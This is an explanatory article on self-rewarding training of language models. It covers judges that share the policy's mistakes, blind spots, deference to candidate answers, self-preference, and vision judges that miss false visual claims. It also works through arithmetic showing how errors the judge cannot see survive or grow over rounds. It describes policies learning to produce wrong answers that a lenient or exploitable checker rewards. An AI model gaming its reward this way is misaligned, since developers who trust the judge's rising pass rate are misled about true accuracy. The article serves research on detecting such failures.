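# Self-rewarding training and the errors a model's own judge cannot detect

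## How a model is trained on its own judgements

Self-rewarding training is a way of improving a language model in which the model writes answers, scores them itself and learns from the scores. Developers repeat the cycle for many rounds, with little or no outside information about which answers are right. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each one and shifts towards the kinds of attempts that score higher. The reward normally comes from a person, a test or an answer key rather than from the model being trained.

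The *policy* is the model being trained, which produces the answers. The *judge* is the model that scores them. In a self-rewarding loop, the judge is the policy itself or a copy of it, so it may well share the policy's mistakes, and a wrong answer that the judge accepts earns the same reward as a right one. Whether such errors grow, persist, or shrink from round to round is an open question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), an analysis of self-generated rewards, describes the conditions under which training without labels works as still unsettled.

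### The loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, describe three steps: sample several answers to a question from the current policy, estimate a reward for each, and update the policy with those rewards. Suppose a shirt costs €40 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. The policy answers four times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ, and produces €50, €48, €48 and €32. The right answer is €50, since 80% of €50 is €40. The €48 comes from adding 20% to the sale price, and the €32 from taking the discount off a second time.

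Suppose the judge then gives 1 to the €50 answer and to both €48 answers, whose working looks sensible, and 0 to the €32 answer. The update adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the three accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected one less likely. Making €32 less likely is an improvement, but nothing in the update favours €50 over €48. Someone watching the scores would not notice this, because no step of the loop checks the answers against the correct one.

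The name comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and a modest amount of human data: 3,200 instructions with human-written responses and 1,630 examples of judging. They kept a judging example only if its scores agreed with people's rankings of the same responses. Training on these examples raised the model's agreement with human rankings, counted pair by pair, from 65.1% to 78.7% before any self-rewarding began.

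The model then generated its own training data. For each new prompt, it wrote four responses and scored each one three times, and the researchers averaged the three scores because they varied. They made a preference pair from the highest-scoring response, marked as the winner, and the lowest-scoring one, marked as the loser, and discarded the pair if the two scores were equal. Training on the first 3,964 pairs produced a second model, which wrote and scored the responses for the 6,942 pairs used to train a third.

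The scoring prompt asks the judge to add up points to a maximum of five. A response earns one point for relevance, one for addressing a substantial part of the question, and one for answering its basic elements in a useful way. The fourth point is for a clear, well-organised response written as an AI assistant would write it, and the fifth is for a response that fits the user's question closely and reflects expert knowledge. No point is specifically for correctness, so a fluent, complete and false response could collect four points without the judge departing from its instructions. This omission is understandable, since Yuan and colleagues wanted a better general assistant, and many requests to an assistant have no single right answer. The prompt's wording greatly affected how often the judge agreed with human rankings. The same starting model agreed on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but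 on only 26.6% with a different five-point prompt that presented the scale as a choice between levels of quality.

The method was attractive because its judge could improve during training. In the usual form of training on human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to people's preferences and then freeze it, so it can't improve. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the policy is also the judge, and judging is one more instruction to follow, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at judging. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose over their three rounds, though they expected the effect to level off. But because the policy and the judge are the same model, a mistake that training strengthens in the policy is also present in the judge.

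### Three sources of self-reward

Tan and colleagues sort self-rewards by where the signal comes from: a judging step, agreement among the model's answers, or the model's confidence.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used a written verdict as the reward. One of their tasks was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, (7 × 3) − 2 makes 19. The judge received the question and the proposed solution, but no reference solution, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". They hoped that a model could competently judge puzzles it often fails to solve, because finding an expression that makes 19 takes search, while checking one takes two lines of arithmetic. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, they kept the judge fixed while the policy changed. They also gave the judge only the text inside the answer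 tags, so that surrounding commentary could not influence the verdict.

A model can also be trained on agreement among its own answers, without a judge. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question 64 times, a program extracts the final answers, and the most frequent one is treated as correct. Each response that matches it gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. On the shirt question this is worse than the lenient judge, because €48 gets two votes and the other two answers get one each, so the correct answer gets no reward. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote in a particular sample. Drawing more answers helps only in the second case.

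A reward from confidence looks at the probabilities the model assigns while it writes. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded what they call self-certainty, the average distance between those probabilities and a completely even spread:

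$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $p_i$ the model's prediction at step $i$, $U$ the even spread, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives each token 25% scores 0 at that step, and a model that gives one token 97% and the rest 1% each scores about 2.1. The score is the same whichever token has the 97%. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) also points out that the measure tracks how peaked the predictions are and does not directly assess the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues defend its use on statistical grounds, arguing that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems and that confidence often goes with being right.

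The usual alternative, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, bases the reward on an answer that can be checked. A program compares the final answer with a key, or runs the model's code against tests. Under this method, only the answer €50 would earn a reward. Such a check is an *external anchor*, a signal that does not come from the model's own judgement. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the quality of this signal does not depend on the state of the model. For example, a compiler applies the same rules to a strong model's program as to a weak one's. A test suite can be incomplete, but its gaps do not come from the policy's misconceptions.

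### Why developers want such loops

A model is trained on its own judgements because external checks, even if better, are often unavailable. Zhao and colleagues point out that mathematics needs experts to write answer keys, and that code needs thorough tests and somewhere to run them. Human preference data also costs money and can carry the annotators' biases. Tan and colleagues consider private document collections and industrial settings, where questions are plentiful but labels are rare. In an example from Simonds and colleagues, a person can look at a design for an M4 bolt and see whether it meets the specification, but would need far longer to write a program that checks every rule.

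A second motive for training a model on its own judgements is that models may surpass the people who would otherwise judge them. Yuan et al. argue that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback, and that training on human preferences may limit a model to human performance. Similarly, He et al. argue that in specialised fields, reliable correct answers become harder to obtain as models match or pass the experts. These are reasons to want a judge better than people, but they give no reason to think that the model is one.

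Early results were encouraging. Zuo and colleagues used majority votes and no labels to raise a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score on AIME 2024, an American competition exam, from 12.9% to 40.2%. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on confidence alone, and it scored 61.2% on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 63.6% for the same model trained with the answer key. Model-based scoring is also used in large production systems. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek-V4 describes a reward model that writes assessments for tasks that are hard to verify. But companies only partly document these practices, and the judge in a production system need not be a copy of the model being trained.

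### From scores to changed behaviour

Most work in this field updates the model with one of two algorithms. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Yuan and colleagues used, learns from pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train on preferences without first building a separate reward model. For each pair, the update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the dispreferred answer down, and it pushes harder when the model still ranks the two the wrong way round. This makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the dispreferred one, but its own probability can fall even as the training loss improves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025)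 reports that both answers often become less likely.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Under the majority vote, the rewards for €50, €48, €48 and €32 are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which gives advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1, so the update makes the correct answer, €50, less likely. With an answer key, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives advantages of about +1.7 for €50 and −0.6 for each of the others. If all four answers had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the reward from that question would not affect the update.

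Behind both algorithms stands the same objective: earn as much reward as possible while staying close to a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy. A parameter β sets the price of moving away. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. He and colleagues apply this to the majority vote. If the winning answer starts with probability $p$, its probability at the optimum is

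$$p^{*} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 50% and β at 1, the winner's probability rises to about 73%. Real runs use a much smaller β (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*), which allows far larger shifts, although a single update makes only part of the shift. The formula contains the reward and the starting probability, and whether the answer is true enters only through the reward.

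### Counting the judge's mistakes

The result of training therefore depends on which answers the judge accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies the *reference-free judge*, which sees the question and an answer but no correct solution, and measures it with a few simple rates. The table shows invented numbers for a policy that gets 40 of 100 answers right.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
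|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 30 of 60, or 50%. The *judge–truth gap* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct: 66% minus 40%, or 26 percentage points. A developer who saw only the judge's scores would overrate the policy by that much. Zhou ties the three together in one equation:

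$$\text{gap} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{FPR} - \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{TPR})$$

TPR and FPR are the true positive and false positive rates. In the table this is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.1, which is again 0.26. Accepting wrong answers widens the gap and rejecting correct ones narrows it, so a poor judge can still have a small gap. If the judge accepted 30 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero, but a quarter of the rewarded answers would be wrong.

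The policy's accuracy matters just as much. In the table, 30 of the 66 rewarded answers are wrong, or 45%. If the policy were right 90 times in 100, a judge with the same two rates would accept 81 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. Only about 6% of the rewarded answers would then be wrong, and the gap would be slightly negative.

Computing any of these rates requires the correct answers, which a loop without labels does not have. Researchers therefore run the loop on benchmarks with known answers, but hide those answers from the judge and keep them out of training, as Zhou did with school mathematics problems. A false-positive rate measured before training still may not hold afterwards, because it depends on which wrong answers the policy writes, and training changes them.

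## What it means for a judge not to see an error

A false-positive rate is an average over wrong answers, so different judges can have the same rate. Suppose a third of the policy's wrong answers to the shirt question are €48. One judge accepts wrong answers at random, 30% of the time. Another accepts €48 90% of the time and rejects every other wrong answer. Both have a false-positive rate of 30%, but only the second has a *blind spot*, a class of wrong answers that the judge systematically accepts.

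If each judge gives nine independent verdicts on the same wrong answer and the majority decides, the first judge accepts the answer only about 10% of the time, while the second accepts it more than 99% of the time. Averaging repeated scores, as Yuan and colleagues did, therefore reduces noise but does not correct a blind spot. It can even mislead a developer, who may take nine identical verdicts as evidence that the judge is reliable.

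### Length bias and self-preference

Model judges also have systematic biases that are not blind spots. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, describe position bias, which favours an answer because of its place in the comparison, and length bias, which favours longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. A length-biased judge favours long answers whether they are right or wrong, so it does the most harm when the wrong answers are longer. Length bias is also easy to detect, because an auditor can pad an answer with repetition and see whether the score rises. The auditor doesn't need to know the right answer for this test, but has to know which answers are wrong to find a blind spot.

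Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over those of other models, seems an obvious explanation when a model misses its own errors. Researchers usually measured it by counting how often a judge voted for its own wrong or inferior answer over a better one. But this count covers only questions the judge answered badly, and on those it might have voted for a bad answer from any model.

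In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control by replacing the judge's own bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only the extra support the judge gave its own answer. They applied this control to four earlier studies, using nine datasets and 16 models. Only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant, and the judge's general uncertainty on such questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When GPT-4 judged summaries of CNN news articles, it supported its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior summaries.

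Some self-preference remains after the control, and larger models show more of it. For the Qwen2.5 family on MMLU, the excess rises with each increase in model size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 points at 72 billion, though the last figure is based on only 50 questions. Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They paired answers that two outside models had scored as equally good, measured how often each judge chose its own, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not include the judge's answers. Across 20 models, more capable models often showed no less self-preference, and sometimes showed more.

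Even so, self-preference probably matters less in a self-rewarding loop than its name suggests. All the candidates come from the policy, so if the judge adds the same bonus to each, GRPO removes the bonus when it subtracts the group's average. A blind spot survives this subtraction because it raises the scores of some wrong answers relative to other answers. Most of what Roytburg and colleagues found was a blind spot of this kind, with a judge favouring wrong answers to questions it could not handle, regardless of their source.

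### Incapacity and deference

A blind spot can arise in two ways. The first is *incapacity*, where the judge cannot perceive or solve something even when asked about it directly. The second is *deference to the candidate*, which some papers call anchoring, where the judge would answer correctly if asked directly but adopts the claims of an answer it is shown.

On the shirt question, asking the judge for the original price without showing it any answer distinguishes incapacity from deference. If the judge replies €48, it accepts €48 because of incapacity. If it replies €50 but still accepts a solution that reads "20% of €40 is €8, so the shirt cost €48", it is deferring to the candidate.

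Incapacity is a particular problem when the judge is a copy of the policy, because both tend to make the same mistake. If the policy writes €48 and the judge also works out €48, the judge will accept that answer, and it may well reject the correct answer of €50. With deference, the model has the knowledge needed to reject the wrong answer but does not use it while judging. A remedy such as commit-first judging, which makes the judge write its own answer before it may use the one it is judging, may therefore help with deference, but it cannot supply an ability that the model lacks.

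Images are useful for studying the two because a researcher can change an answer's claims about a picture without changing its reasoning.

### Altering only the visual facts

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They started from a correct answer to a question about an image and had a model write a copy with a false visual detail, such as a wrong count, colour or position. The copy kept the original's format and logic, and its final answer changed to match the false detail. For example, if a picture shows three red cubes and two blue ones, the correct answer gives a total of five. The altered copy reports three blue cubes instead of two, then adds correctly to get six.

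The judge makes an error if it scores the altered copy as high as the correct answer or higher. Park and colleagues then asked the judge the visual question directly. They attributed the error to incapacity if the judge answered incorrectly, and to deference if it answered correctly. The table gives the results for an ordinary vision-language model, a model built for judging, and the same judging model after the training described below. The shares do not always add up to 100% because of rounding.

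| Judge | Correct | Incapacity | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge after training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Deference caused more than half of the errors in every row. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, preferred the false copy or called a tie in 16.4% of comparisons even though it answered the visual question correctly when asked directly. The split is approximate because a lucky guess on the direct question makes incapacity look like deference. Even if some of the 16.4% is luck, a judge's ability to answer questions about images is a poor guide to how well it checks the answers it is given.

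Park and colleagues also made copies with both false visual facts and faulty reasoning. The untrained judges told these apart from correct answers more than 80% of the time, and their accuracy fell by over 10% when only the visual facts were false. This is probably because a judge can spot bad reasoning without the image. If an answer lists three red cubes and three blue ones but gives a total of seven, a judge can catch the addition error from the text alone. If the total is six but the cubes were miscounted, the judge has to check the image to find the error.

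A judge can therefore do well on a benchmark of ordinary wrong answers, many of which have several faults, and still miss a well-reasoned answer based on a misperception. If training teaches a policy to reason more coherently, its answers will contain fewer textual clues to its visual mistakes.

Park and colleagues propose training the judge on such cases. Their Perceptually Perturbed Judgment Dataset contains about 3,000 items, each with a correct answer, a copy with false visual facts, and a copy with both false visual facts and faulty reasoning. The judge ranks the three from best to worst. It is trained with GRPO and receives a reward of 1 for the correct order, 0 for the reverse, and 1/3 or 2/3 for the orders in between. As the table shows, this training nearly halved Flex-Judge's deference errors and had a smaller effect on incapacity.

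The improvement is easy to overstate, because the test used the same kind of alteration as the training data. In a broader test, Flex-Judge's correlation with human scores (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.404 to 0.454 after training on ordinary preference pairs, and to 0.458 after training on pairs from the new dataset. Rewarding the full ranking raised it to 0.476. Ordinary preference data thus supplied most of the gain in general judging. The method also depends on known reference answers, because the researchers kept an answer as correct only if it matched one.

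Park and colleagues had models write the false copies in their dataset because models are more reliable at producing a subtle visual error than at detecting one, which matters for self-rewarding training more widely. Simonds and colleagues had hoped for the opposite with Countdown, where checking a solution takes less work than finding it. A false claim about a picture is easy to write, but checking it requires the same perception that may have failed in the first place.

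### When the more informative answer is wrong

A judge may also accept a false answer because it seems more informative. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a park with a bench and a question asking for the park's name. Answer A correctly states that the image does not show the name. Answer B gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on the bench, which has no such inscription. Human annotators chose A, but the model acting as judge chose B. When asked the question directly, the same model correctly replied that the name could not be determined from the image.

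The judge is deferring to the candidate answer here, since the model's own reply contradicts the answer it chose. The judge's instructions may also have contributed. Common judging prompts, including the one used here, list helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail as criteria alongside accuracy. Answer B looks better on several of these, and only the image shows that it is inaccurate. Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt has no point specifically for correctness, which makes such a verdict even easier to reach.

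To find out how common the problem is, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which of two answers was more informative, meaning which added more explanations, facts or examples beyond a minimal reply. GPT-4o saw the question and the answers but not the image, and it agreed with human annotators more than 90% of the time. The researchers then compared judges' accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer with their accuracy when people preferred the less informative one, usually because the more informative answer was false.

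| Judge | More informative answer is better | More informative answer is worse | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

For the first four judges, accuracy dropped by 40.6 to 59.0 points. A judge that tossed a coin would score 50% in both groups. GPT-4o scored 26.3% in the second, so it chose the worse answer in almost three cases out of four. Noise cannot produce a result so far below chance. (GPT-4o also decided which answers counted as more informative, which may have inflated its own figure, but the other judges show the same pattern.)

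The overall score hides this. GPT-4o agreed with people in 66.5% of all comparisons, but the more informative answer was the worse one in only 32% of them. If such comparisons made up half the total, its accuracy would be about 56%. A loop that trains a policy to give fuller answers could raise their share, and the judge would become less accurate even though it had not changed.

Length bias explains some of the effect, but most of it remains when the answers are about equally long. Informative answers tend to be longer, so Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer without adding information, then kept only pairs that differed by no more than five words in length. GPT-4o's drop in accuracy shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7.

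Zou and colleagues also measured how much judges gain from the image, using an *image reliance score*, which is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. The score never reached 5 points across six models and two benchmarks, and they concluded that judges are "nearly blind to images". GPT-4o scored 66.5% with the image and 65.5% without it on one benchmark, and 61.1% and 57.9% on the other. LLaVA-1.6 34B did slightly better without the image on one benchmark.

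### Looking at an image without acting on it

That conclusion is stronger than the score supports. The image reliance score is a difference between two averages, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the image corrects ten verdicts in a hundred and makes ten others wrong, the score is zero even though the image changed a fifth of the verdicts. Zou and colleagues' own data also suggest that the judges made some use of the images. Without the images, the bias towards informative answers grew by as much as 18.6 points, and the images helped more when the informative answer was the worse one.

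Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that removing an image tests whether a judge reacts to having an image, not whether it uses what the image shows. In one part of their study, four proprietary judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was replaced by a blank one, but in only 57% when it was replaced by an unrelated one. Four open models changed 24% of their verdicts for a blank image and 41% for an unrelated one.

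A more careful test edits the image and leaves the text alone. Suppose a chart has a bar at 40, and the answer under judgement claims that the bar stands at 50. The researcher redraws the bar at 50, which makes the claim true, and checks whether the verdict changes. Some verdicts change whenever an image file is altered, so Khanbayov and Kurban subtract the rate of change after a harmless re-encoding of the original image:

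$$\text{grounding score} = \Pr(\text{verdict changes after the edit}) - \Pr(\text{verdict changes after re-encoding})$$

A judge that ignores images scores 0, but so can a judge that uses the image and misses the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the *perceptibility confound*. To separate the two cases, they added a second test on the original image, in which the judge scores a correct answer and a copy of that answer with one false visual claim. The judge's *detection rate* is how often it scores the correct answer higher. A judge that cannot use the image should do so no more than half the time, because it cannot tell which answer is correct.

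Under their assumptions, the two measurements also reveal how much more often the judge reads the original image correctly than the edited one:

$$\text{missed edits} = \text{detection rate} - \text{grounding score} - \Pr(\text{verdict changes after re-encoding})$$

Averaged over four datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a detection rate of 0.87 and a grounding score of 0.70. The rate of change after re-encoding was about 0.03, which leaves about 0.14 of the 0.17 gap for missed edits. Someone who saw only the grounding score would underrate how well the model reads the images it normally receives.

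Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets, for 36 combinations. In six of these, the grounding score was below 0.20, low enough for an auditor to dismiss the judge, while the detection rate was above one half. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 Vision ranked the correct answer above the false copy every time on a set of science questions, yet its grounding score was zero. That set had only 22 questions, and the zero may not mean that the judge missed the edits. In a follow-up experiment on the same dataset, they found that judges' scores could change after an edit without crossing the threshold for a different verdict. Either way, it would be wrong to say that the judge ignored the image.

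Even so, on the two larger datasets, the typical judge acted on only about 54% of the edits to details that it could otherwise read. When judges had to choose among several candidate answers about charts, the share of visually wrong picks ranged from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 71% for Llama 3.2 Vision. Neither the grounding score nor the detection rate reliably predicted which judges would choose badly. This choice matters most in a self-rewarding loop, because a wrong answer earns the reward if the judge picks it, whether or not the judge used the image.

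The confound is a smaller problem for the evidence from Park and colleagues, who changed the answer and left the image as it was. Khanbayov and Kurban consider this the better kind of test, since judges in practice receive unedited images. Their own method cannot separate incapacity from deference, because a judge gives the same unchanged verdict whether it fails to perceive an edit or perceives it but defers to the text. Park and colleagues' direct question is rough, but it does separate the two.

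### Perception in current frontier models

Most of the judges in these experiments are small or a generation old, and better perception should reduce incapacity. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges that Khanbayov and Kurban first tested, had the highest grounding score. But perception is still a weak point even in the strongest models.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less on visual questions than on questions about text and symbols. If judging follows the same pattern,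 telling a judge to think longer will do more to help it catch a faulty calculation than a miscount of the mugs in an image.

The best models' failures on this exam look more like noise than inability. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and reached 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repeated attempt and every close variant of a question. Repeated judging could remove some of these errors. The exam does not measure deference, because the models never see anyone else's answer, so a model that counts the mugs correctly might still accept a fluent answer with the wrong number.

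Models fail more clearly on harder visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses tasks that require searching an image piece by piece, such as counting separate regions or connected shapes. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85, or 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 failed all five examples of 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Five examples give only a rough result for each kind, but the overall gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger set of 2,876 questions chosen because people find them easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

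Closer inspection also doesn't reliably make up for weak perception. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer questions about scientific images and can run code and use tools to examine them. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, completed 103 of 161 tasks (64%) correctly on all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost the same, 60% and 59%, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

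## When an undetected error grows and when it only survives

If a judge misses some errors and a model trains on its verdicts, those errors might seem certain to multiply. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The judge accepts a class of wrong answers.
2. The policy can produce answers of that class.
3. Training makes accepted answers more likely.
4. Nothing in the loop corrects the judge.
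5. So these errors grow from round to round.

The first premise is well supported, at least for judges of images. The second is true of any mistake the policy already makes, because the judge scores the policy's own answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which training only changes the proportions of the kinds of answer the policy already gives, so a kind with zero probability stays at zero. In this model, training can't spread an error the policy never makes or teach it a correct method it never tries.

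The third premise is too imprecise to support the conclusion. GRPO makes an answer more likely only if it scores above its group's average. An error grows at the expense of correct answers only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts them. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the design of the training loop. Some developers freeze the judge, while others let it change along with the policy, which can improve or worsen it.

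The conclusion that undetected errors "grow" is also ambiguous, because it can mean three things. The errors the judge misses may become a larger share of the remaining errors, become a larger share of all answers, or replace correct answers and so lower true accuracy. Only the third means the model gets more questions wrong than before.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that the judge filters the policy's answers in each round, and the policy then learns to reproduce the accepted ones in the proportions in which they passed. The share of each kind of answer then follows a simple rule:

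$$\text{new share} \propto \text{old share} \times \text{acceptance rate}$$

The shares are rescaled to add up to 100%. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general form of the rule, which multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that depends on the judge's score. For a filter, the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it.

Suppose a policy answers correctly 50% of the time, makes errors visible to the judge 30% of the time, and makes errors invisible to the judge 20% of the time. The judge accepts all the correct answers, all the invisible errors and a tenth of the visible errors, which together make up 73% of the answers (50% + 20% + 3%). After one round, 68.5% of answers are therefore correct, 27.4% are invisible errors and 4.1% are visible errors. Further rounds remove the remaining visible errors, and the shares approach 71.4% correct and 28.6% invisible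 errors.

The invisible errors have grown in two of the three senses. They made up 40% of all errors at the start, 87% after one round and almost 99% after two. Their share of all answers has also risen, from 20% to 28.6%. In the third sense they have only survived, because accuracy has risen by 21 points and there are still two invisible errors for every five correct answers, as there were at the start. As the visible errors disappeared, the shares of invisible errors and correct answers rose in the same proportion. The judge's pass rate climbs from 73% towards 100%, so a developer with no other information would conclude that the model had become perfect.

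Now suppose the judge prefers invisible errors to correct answers, as judges of images often do when the wrong answer is more informative. It accepts 95% of invisible errors, 80% of correct answers and, as before, 10% of visible errors. The ratio of invisible errors to correct answers grows by a factor of 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, in every round. The table compares this judge with the merely blind one.

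| Rounds | Blind judge: correct | Blind judge: invisible errors | Preferring judge: correct | Preferring judge: invisible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 27.4% | 64.5% | 30.6% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 28.4% | 63.6% | 35.8% |
| 5 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% | 69.0% |

With the judge that prefers invisible errors, accuracy peaks after one round and drops below its starting level in the sixth. Training removes visible errors quickly, which produces the early gain, while the judge's preference adds invisible errors more slowly. An experiment stopped after one or two rounds would look successful. The judge's pass rate can't be used to detect the decline, because it rises throughout, from 62% to 90%.

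A judge that is poor at spotting an error can still get rid of it. If the judge accepted 60% of the invisible errors and every correct answer, the ratio of invisible errors to correct answers would fall by 40% a round, and after ten rounds only about 0.2% of answers would be invisible errors. The outcome depends on how often the judge accepts an error compared with a correct answer. The error survives if the judge accepts both equally often, and the ratio grows without limit only if the judge accepts the error more often.

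### Why the starting error rate misleads

Rad and colleagues reach a seemingly more optimistic result. They treat GRPO as a form of natural selection in which correct and incorrect answers compete, and find that the direction of training depends on the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Wrong answers die out if the difference is positive, and noise in the judge only delays this, but they take over if it is negative.

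They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, on Python problems. They ran each program against tests and then flipped some of the results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training and 20.8% after training with accurate rewards. When the checker accepted correct programs 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones, the model reached 14.6% to 16.0%. When it accepted both equally often, the model barely improved, to 13.4%. When it accepted 60% of wrong programs and only 50% of correct ones, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

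The blind judge in the example leaves more than a quarter of the answers permanently wrong, even though it looks safe by this measure. It accepts every correct answer and, at the start, 46% of wrong ones, a difference of 54 points. But a blind spot, unlike random flips, makes some wrong answers more likely to be accepted than others. Training removes the errors that the judge can catch, so its false-positive rate on the rest climbs from 46% to 88% after one round and 99% after two. The difference shrinks towards zero and learning stops. For the preferring judge, the difference starts at 36 points and turns negative after one round, and accuracy then begins to fall. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates can change during training, and that their equation gives only the direction at each moment. A developer who measured the judge only once, before training, would miss the change.

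In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic errors by training two open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on long sums of decimal numbers. With an accurate checker, both models rose from about 20% correct to about 90%. The researchers then built specific faults into the checker while tracking the true answers separately.

Random faults only delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues had found. But when the checker also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the model had little left to learn from. Its accuracy levelled off below the normal result, which is the blind judge's plateau occurring in a real training run.

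The starting false-positive rate predicted the damage poorly. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the checker accepted by limiting it to one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start than the two-sided one, but models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

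### When blindness turns into preference

One of their results doesn't fit the simple selection rule. They made the checker accept any answer containing a chosen word. Accuracy levelled off when the word was "Certainly" but collapsed to almost zero when it was "python". Correct answers always earned the full reward, so the checker didn't favor wrong answers in either case.

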